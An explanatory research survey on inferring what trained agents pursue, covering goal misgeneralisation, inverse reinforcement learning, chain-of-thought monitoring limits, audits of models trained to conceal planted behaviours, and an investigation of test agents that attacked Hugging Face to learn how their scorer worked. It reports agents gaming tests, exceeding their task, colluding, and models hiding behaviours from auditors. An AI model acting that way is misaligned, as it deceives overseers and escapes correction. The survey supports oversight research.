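Equal bonuses also don't make the two objectives equally likely to develop. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended objective or that earn reward more often. In the grid, an agent earns nearly all its legibility bonus in the first three steps, before reaching anything. The bonus could therefore strengthen a habit of going right more than a habit of reaching the coin. None of the legibility studies described earlier tested this, but a researcher could by training CoinRun agents with and without the bonus and then moving the coin.

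The last step of the argument needs a qualification. An observer who sees the agent walk past the coin in a new situation has evidence that it was after something else. But that evidence comes late, and she may take the behaviour for a mistake. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. For example, an agent that had only seen the coin beside a wall might not recognise it elsewhere.

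The argument therefore holds when the training situations do not distinguish the given goal from other possible goals. A designer who suspects this needs another way to find the learned objective before making it legible.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

In Faria's experiment, inverse reinforcement learning identified an agent's goal from a few examples of its behaviour, but it only had to choose among six listed goals. If any reward function is possible, many of them can explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) credits this point to Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem.

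The softmax observer shows why. Suppose she knows exactly how probable each action is in each state, along with β, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. She can pick any number c(s) for each state and define

Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + c(s)

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Q is then the Q-function for the reward r. Applying softmax to Q gives back the observed policy π, because c(s) cancels. Every choice of c therefore gives a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. In a maze with 625 cells, the observer can freely choose 625 numbers, one value of c for each cell.

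Watching the agent for longer improves her estimate of π but gives her no information about c. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general problem that several reward functions usually remain possible even with unlimited data. It groups together reward functions that an observer cannot distinguish using a given kind of data.

Some of these differences are harmless. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an agent whose own reward function is unknown and who also receives a known reward for each task. If two possible reward functions for the agent lead to the same optimal policies in every environment and for every task reward, an observer who confuses them can still predict those policies correctly. This happens only if the two functions differ by the same constant in every state.

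Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environments the observer has seen but to different behaviour in others. In CoinRun, an observer can't distinguish a reward for reaching the coin from a reward for reaching the right end of the level until someone moves the coin away from there. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because better experiments can remove it.

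The swapped grid is such an experiment. Suppose the observer now lists four possible objectives: the coin, the gem, the object on the right and the object on the left. The agent she watches learned to go right. The table gives her beliefs, with β = 1, after the agent takes three steps right in the training layout and then three more in the swapped one.

| What the observer has seen | Coin | Gem | Object on the right | Object on the left |
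|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Three steps right, coin on the right | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| Then three steps right, coin on the left | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.000 |

In the training layout, the coin is the object on the right, so no route can make the observer more than 50% confident that the agent is pursuing the coin. One run in the swapped layout, where they are different objects, is enough to show which one it is pursuing.

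*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a condition under which observing an agent in two environments is enough to recover its reward function, apart from an added constant. The environments must have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Roughly, the condition is that reward functions that explain the agent's behavior in both environments can differ only by a constant. With 625 states and five actions, this involves 3,125 equations with 1,250 unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have effects that vary enough.

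These results assume a lot about the agent. Arghal and colleagues list the assumptions under which behavioural experiments can identify a goal: the agent sees everything and maximises its utility perfectly, even in new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that errors in an agent's own model of the world limit what anyone can infer about its goals. For example, the agent that can't recognise a moved coin behaves like one that has no interest in coins.

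### Measuring whether behaviour has a goal at all

Before looking for an agent's objective, a researcher could check whether its behaviour is goal-directed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can reasonably ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure compares two predictions of the agent's actions. One comes from a softmax policy for a proposed utility function U, and the other treats all actions as equally likely:

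MEG(U) = max_β E[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and |A| is the number of available actions. The calculation uses whichever β predicts the agent best, whereas the legible planners described earlier assume a value of β.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best softmax prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. A random guess has −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends just as strongly on where the cheese is.

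MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness doesn't change if someone multiplies the utility function by a constant, and it is zero if the agent can't affect the outcome. When the utility function is unknown, they search a class of functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. But in the CoinRun training levels the coin is always at the right end, so a utility function for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end have the same value and get identical scores. The researchers tested their algorithms only on a small scale.

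Langosco and colleagues used a related test to tell goal misgeneralisation apart from a loss of skill. It compares how well a route fits a goal-directed agent heading for some cell with how well it fits a "device" that follows a fixed rule linking what it sees to an action. They generated routes in a 20 by 20 grid with hand-written rules that imitate different outcomes of training.

| Route | Probability that it came from a goal-directed agent |
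|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its training position | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the training position after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the misgeneralising agent as goal-directed, and the same calculation gives a probability for each possible goal cell. But the possible goals again came from a list, this time of every accessible cell in a small grid. Langosco and colleagues say that sensible prior probabilities for objectives are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

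### Reading plans inside a network

An observer who can look inside an agent's network has more evidence than its actions alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, here four of each on an 8 by 8 board. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, without a built-in planner or a model of how the game works.

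Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the agent's internal activations. For each square on the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

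To check that the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to a solution. They then edited the activations so that the plan followed the long route. As a control, they made edits of the same size in random directions. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Network layer | Agent's route, probe edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, probe edit | Box's route, random edit |
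|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network makes plans and acts on them. However, the probes could find only concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. A decoded plan also shows which box will go to which target, but not what the agent would pursue if the game changed.

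Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same type in more detail. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that matches the board, and they found that 59 of them directly represent future movements. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network extends paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and removes paths that run into obstacles.

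Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the network's internal scoring of paths with its training reward. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 in training, but path length has no effect on the activations that represent a path. The network usually takes the shorter route only because shorter paths connect to their targets sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

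They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, an AI system that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and that it has its own value function. This conclusion depends on treating the activations as values, but they list several ways the activations don't behave like a Q-function. They also call the difference between this value function and the training reward benign. Their main analysis covers one network, although a simpler check found the same pattern in four others.

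In both Sokoban studies, the network did what its designers intended. Neither study shows that the same tools would reveal an unintended objective.

### Agents with no single objective

A search for an agent's learned objective assumes that it has one. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco's maze networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. They tested it on 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places split. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the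 time.

Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. It would make no further difference to a planner that minimized steps, so nearby cheese seems to trigger a habit in the network. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context.

They also found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that track the position of the cheese. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze. Neither this edit nor real cheese always drew the network there, but real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network probably respond to cheese too.

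Arghal and colleagues saw something similar in a language model whose prompt told it to reach a goal square. When they added a key that had no use, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more order in agents' preferences. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and most of the agents then trained on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of them new, in 100 mazes per pair. For each agent, they fitted one score to each object and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. These predictions were correct for 89.73% of the pairs left out of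 the fitting, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Those scores also show that an agent's objective depends on its training history. Agents still valued features of their first object after training on a second. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and valued the new feature less. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences a lot.

Brown and Young's results weaken the case that trained agents have only disconnected habits, at least for simple choices between two objects. But a ranking of 24 objects isn't a single goal that an observer could name. The rankings may also depend on the training setup. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than colour, while Langosco's agent followed colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line.

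### Legibility as prediction

If an agent has no single objective, an observer can still learn to predict what it will do. A definition of legibility could use the probability she gives to the agent's actual choices in new situations:

predictive legibility = E[ log P(choice in a new situation | behaviour seen so far) ]

This formula contains no true goal. Unlike predictability as described earlier, it doesn't require the observer to know the agent's goal.

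In the grid with the coin and the gem, an observer who has seen only the training layout cannot predict which way the agent will go when the objects swap places. The agent can't help her by exaggerating its route, because in that layout every route to the coin is also a route to the object on the right. She needs to see the agent in another layout, which only the designer can arrange. Much of the work of making a trained agent legible is therefore choosing the situations in which people watch it, rather than choosing its movements.

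*Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents through their behaviour, notes that people can describe an agent's strategy after studying its sequences of actions, but that this is slow, subjective and hard to scale. Brown and Young tested each agent on 27,600 mazes. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences directly from its training history, which suggests that a designer could help observers by telling them how the agent was trained.

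Access to an agent's plans can also help an observer predict its actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a program to predict the next five moves of Sokoban agents. One agent, MuZero, chooses moves by simulating the future with a learned model of the game. Given only the board and the current move, the program predicted all five of MuZero's moves correctly 40% of the time. When it also saw the future that MuZero had simulated most often, it did so 87% of the time. For a network of the type that Bush and colleagues studied, access to internal activations gave only a moderate improvement.

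An observer can predict an agent well even if the agent's objective is wrong. After watching one run with the coin moved, the observer can easily predict the CoinRun agent, because it goes to the right. A designer can use such a run to discover the problem before relying on the agent.

Predictions that hold in tested situations may fail elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned goals might behave as intended whenever doing so serves those goals. An agent trained only to be predictable could earn the highest score by standing still, so its designer would have to keep the task reward too.

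## How observable are the intentions of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, opening web pages and using other software, usually after a person has described the task in ordinary words. A designer can learn what such an agent tends to do by testing it in many situations. A user wants to know what it is trying to do in the current task, preferably before it finishes.

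None of the conditions that make legible planning possible hold for language-model agents. Any sentence can be an instruction, so nobody can list the candidate goals. The observer may be a person who reads only a final summary or a second language model that reads thousands of steps, and neither has a Q-function for every goal. The agent's given goal is in its instructions, but nobody has a description of its learned objective.

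One part of the problem is easier with language-model agents, because the user wrote the instruction and doesn't have to pick out the given goal from thousands of others. She still has to judge whether the agent is pursuing what she meant, by means she would accept.

Suppose she asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. The agent may be trying to fix the fault in the program, or only to get a pass, for example by making the program return the expected answer in that one test. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how different evidence would change her belief about which it is trying to do. The probabilities are illustrative, and each row starts from a prior of 0.50.

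| What the observer sees | Probability if the aim is a repair | Probability if the aim is only a pass | Belief in a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the test and the program | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The agent writes extra tests before changing anything | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| The agent states that it will repair the fault | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| The agent's written reasoning never mentions a shortcut | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
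| The same, from an agent that seldom writes such thoughts down | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

An agent's actions, statements and written reasoning can each be strong or weak evidence of its intentions, depending on how differently an agent with another aim would have behaved. For language-model agents, this is mostly unknown.

### What actions reveal

There is very little research on making language-model agents' actions legible in the roboticists' sense, meaning that an observer can infer the agent's aim early. No published method appears to choose these agents' actions for that purpose.

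*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" in another sense, to mean the capacity to represent an agent's planning, tool choices and intermediate reasoning in terms that users and other affected people can understand. It recommends that developers build interfaces that combine plan summaries with records of tool use, and that organisations deploying agents decide which consequential decisions to flag to users as they happen. These measures explain an agent's behaviour but don't change which actions it takes.

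Some related work uses language models as observers of agents that are not trying to be understood. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks language models to judge agents that operate a computer. For every step, the judge identifies which subgoal the agent is working on and whether it is making progress, and the researchers compare these labels with human ones. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a language model some moves in a blocks world and a list of possible goals, and asks which goal fits best.

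A language model could also stand in for a human observer while a planner searches for legible behaviour, but it would have to account for what the person can see. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a robot that steps to its left to show which of two places it is heading for. In one variant, the robot wears a label describing it as not legible, but the print is too small for the person to read, so the label should not affect the model's estimate of what the person infers. In another, the person's view is blurred, which should change the estimate.

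A robot in a grid has few possible actions, which limits how quickly it can reveal its goal. A language-model agent can write any command, so it does not have this limit, but many useful commands, such as opening a test file, serve almost any aim. The action that reveals which aim a coding agent has may be its final edit, and by then it has already done what the user was worried about.

Writing extra tests first is a legible action because it takes time, and an agent that aims only for a pass has little reason to do it. But if developers rewarded agents for writing extra tests, agents with either aim would learn to write them. The two probabilities in the table would then be almost equal, and the user could infer little about the agent's aim from the action.

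An agent's mistakes also make its actions weaker evidence of its goal. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents that move through grid worlds described in text. They estimated the agents' beliefs about their surroundings by questioning the agents and examining their internal activations, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how the agents valued each action. The agents often represented this information more reliably than they acted on it. A softmax observer would therefore sometimes take a poor move as evidence of a different goal when the agent had the right information but failed to use it. Arghal and colleagues likewise conclude that the assumptions under which behaviour can identify a goal are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

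The observer may also not see the actions themselves. She usually sees a log that the agent keeps of its own reasoning, actions and results. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that such a log is evidence only as far as the agent is cooperative. The log also records only whole actions, so if the agent runs a script, the log shows that the script ran but not what it did to the user's files. *AgentSpy* therefore gathers evidence about what programs do on the machine without relying on the agent's account.

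Even a full record of an agent's actions can be a weak basis for judging it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared monitors that saw only an agent's actions with monitors that saw its written reasoning, and the action-only monitors did much worse. The models were small (at most 2.6 billion parameters), so the size of the difference may not carry over to the largest systems.

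### Could an agent simply state its goal?

A language-model agent could announce its goal in a sentence and then work as efficiently as it likes, so making its actions legible may seem unnecessary. This is a serious objection, because a sentence can carry much more information than the first few steps of a route. For example, a household robot could name any one of the 1,023 combinations of ten chores before moving.

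Miura and Zilberstein's 2024 model shows what the objection assumes. At each step, the agent takes an action and either sends a message or stays silent. A message can carry a penalty, but it does not change the world. Each message is a claim true of some candidate goals and false of others. The observer expects the agent to send a true message with probability α and a false one with probability ε, and to stay silent otherwise.

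The tests used α = 0.4 and ε = 0.1. One maze has five possible goals, each blue or green and a circle or square. Two of the four messages are true of any goal, so the message "green" has a probability of 0.2 if the goal is green and 0.05 if it is blue. Receiving it quadruples the odds that the goal is green.

The best plan in this maze combines movement and messages. The agent first moves north-east, which is inefficient for goals B and D and leaves A, C and E about equally likely. It then sends "green", which lowers the probability of E, a blue goal, from about a third to about a ninth. Finally it sends "square", which separates C from A. If it had sent "green" first, D would have remained likely, because D is also green.

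Messages are most useful when actions fail. In another of their examples, a robot arm sorts rubbish into bins and sometimes drops an item in the wrong one. If a water bottle lands in the general waste, an observer can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot has the wrong idea about where bottles go, unless a message names the intended bin. Similarly, when a coding agent deletes the wrong file, its user can't tell whether it made a slip or misunderstood which file to delete.

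A message changes the observer's belief only because she assumes that true messages are more common than false ones. In the coding example, one statement would raise the belief in a repair from 0.50 to 0.80 for an observer with the same α and ε. Because the model treats each message as independent evidence, five identical statements would raise it to 0.999, although a real user would learn little from the repetition.

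The assumption is reasonable for a robot whose designer wrote the goal into its planner, because the designer can also program it to report that goal truthfully. It is less well supported when an agent's objective is learned and unknown. An agent that only wants a pass might promise a repair because its training contains many helpful-sounding promises. If it does so as often as an agent that intends a repair, the promise is not evidence of which goal the agent has.

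Miura and Zilberstein's observer also doesn't consider that the agent may be trying to influence her. They note that a planner could model an observer who does, but leave this and tests on people to future work. Users of a language-model agent know that it is addressing them, so the simpler observer is a poor model of them.

A sincere statement can also turn out to be wrong. Many agents write a plan before they act, and *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls a mismatch between the plan and the agent's later actions a "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined failed runs of systems in which a planner sets subgoals and an actor carries them out. The actor departed from the plan in 31.1% of these runs. In 85.0% of them, the planner and the actor disagreed at least once about the current state of the task, so the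 plan could describe a situation that no longer existed. These figures rely on a language model's labels and exclude successful runs, so they don't show how often plans mislead in general. When given reliable information about the state, the planner and the actor disagreed less and succeeded more often.

Explanations from a separate model are not necessarily better. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) used language models to explain an agent's behaviour to an operator. The agent matches electricity generation to demand. When it took an objectively wrong action, the explainers justified it 80% to 95% of the time. When the researchers fed the agent false readings, none of 30 explanations mentioned a problem. The test used only 20 wrong actions for each explainer, and the models, such as GPT-4o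 and Claude 3 Opus, are old. But Raval and colleagues also point out that nothing checks an explanation before the operator acts on it, a design fault that a better model would not fix.

An agent's statements about its intentions are most useful as commitments that someone can check. If a coding agent states that it will change only one function, the user can compare this with the edit. She can't check a statement about the agent's aim in the same way.

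### Reading the written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this gives safety researchers a new but fragile opportunity. Anca Dragan, who helped to define legibility for robots in 2013, is one of the paper's many authors. As *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) restates it, the argument has three steps:

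1. Today's models reason in ordinary language, which people and other models can read.
2. If a task is hard enough, the model can't do it without writing the reasoning out, so the text contains steps that matter.
3. A monitor can therefore read the text for signs that the model intends to misbehave.

Developers could lose the opportunity to look for a model's intentions in its written reasoning if they change how they train models, such as what they reward, or adopt architectures that reason internally instead of in text.

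A model uses written reasoning to work on the task, whereas a statement of intent, such as a promise to repair the fault, can be entirely separate from the work. A model that needs several written steps to find a shortcut has to write something about the shortcut. Okcu and colleagues provide some evidence that such reasoning affects behaviour. When they placed the beginning of an agent's reasoning about one decision in front of another decision and forced the agent to act, its action followed the transplanted reasoning.

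*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states a necessary condition for monitoring in mathematical form. With X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning and O for the output, the quantity

I(Z; O | X)

must be greater than zero. This is the mutual information between reasoning and output given the prompt, or how much the reasoning adds to what the prompt already tells a monitor about the output. If the coding agent writes the same reasoning whether or not it is about to take a shortcut, the quantity is zero and a monitor gains nothing by reading it.

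The condition is not sufficient, because a real monitor may miss information that an ideal one would find. The information term that Strouse and colleagues used to train agents in grid environments has the same weakness.

The second step of the argument for monitoring is also weaker than it looks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases in which a model needed its written reasoning for the task, yet a monitor could not tell from the text what had influenced the result. Such failures therefore can't all come from models choosing an answer first and justifying it afterwards. The study covers only harmless behaviours and models with up to 31 billion parameters, and a model could get full marks on its score by listing every possible influence.

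Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects the computation behind an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that showing reasoning is faithful does not show that it is monitorable, or vice versa. Reasoning might reflect the computation accurately in terms that a monitor can't follow, or it might leave out most of the computation and still mention a shortcut the model took. With agents, there are two more links to check, from the reasoning to the action and from the action to the monitor.

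Measuring the text itself takes less work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a language model to rate legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. The coding agent can score high on both by giving a complete, readable argument for an edit that it made for a different reason.

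Most recently, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning. A model that writes less about its shortcuts moves the observer from the fourth row of the table towards the fifth, where reasoning that mentions no shortcuts is barely evidence of anything.

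A model's architecture can also make its reasoning harder to observe. A looped model passes its input through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of this design in Astra alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Both men co-wrote the 2025 paper.

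*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each condition in a chain of five that must all hold for monitoring to work. Developers would choose the best available measurement for each. When several indicators show a problem, monitoring first failed at the earliest broken condition. The paper reports that every failure it found in earlier research breaks at least one of the five, which is some evidence that the list is complete, though only for failures that researchers already know about.

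### Searching for what somebody planted

An auditor who can't rely on an agent's statements can still question it, test it and examine its internal workings. To find out how well these methods work, researchers need models whose hidden tendencies they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, built from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

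They trained each behaviour into the models using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models, again in two ways, not to disclose the behaviour when asked. The models kept their behaviours but disclosed them much less often than before. A developer can therefore train a model to give false or evasive answers about itself, which is direct evidence against relying on a model's statements alone.

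The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model under investigation and use one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if a third model judged that at least one guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
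|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from an existing automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and many varied prompts, with the first words of each answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat and many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat and many varied prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat and an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

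The three best tools use a helper model to write the prompts, and without it the same techniques did no better than chat. The training method mattered even more than the tool. Plain-text continuation found over 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, but gave only modest gains in models trained on demonstrations.

Tools that examine or change a model's internal activations were less effective. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, and made almost no difference on models trained from demonstrations. Some tools found relevant evidence in separate tests but did not help the auditor. The auditor sometimes used them too little, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess.

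These audits were easier than a real one because the auditor had ten guesses and knew that somebody had planted a behaviour. A developer examining an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so she would also need to know how often the method reports hidden behaviours that don't exist.

The planted behaviours also vary in how much they resemble objectives. Flattery shows up in ordinary answers, and the auditor usually found it by chatting with the model. Loyalty to a country is closer to an objective, since the model would have to serve the country in different ways in different situations. Even when the auditor guesses correctly, the guess describes only a pattern of behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model would pursue the same end by new means, as the swapped grid did for the agent that went right.

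A planted behaviour can also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them to test a new detection method. A model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly at least 20 percentage points above that of an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all seven. Excluding the other six makes the test cleaner but also easier, because auditors would most need help finding tendencies that rarely appear.

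### Finding a motive afterwards

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did so. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on it with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

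METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked, though an outsider might have guessed that they wanted the answers to their test. Actions alone would have been poor evidence for separating these motives, because both give an agent reason to look for the same files. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to each other. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could compare what an agent told others with its own reasoning.

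The reasoning also revealed beliefs that the actions didn't. Many agents were confident that their assigned task was impossible, so they had little interest in a legitimate solution. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. An observer who assumed that the agents knew the real rules would have struggled to explain much of what they did. Similarly, an observer whose map differs from the robot's can misread an efficient route.

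METR found that agents joined in the activity even though they recognised it was outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to other agents and were generally inclined to help them. Nobody had listed a goal like this for the observer, and the investigators found it only by reading what the agents had written.

The investigation took six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading, so METR warns that its account may be too charitable. About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had presented a misleading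 picture.

The investigators could not question the model responsible for the other 95%, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Their agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could therefore identify a probable motive for one episode, but not the objective the model had learned.
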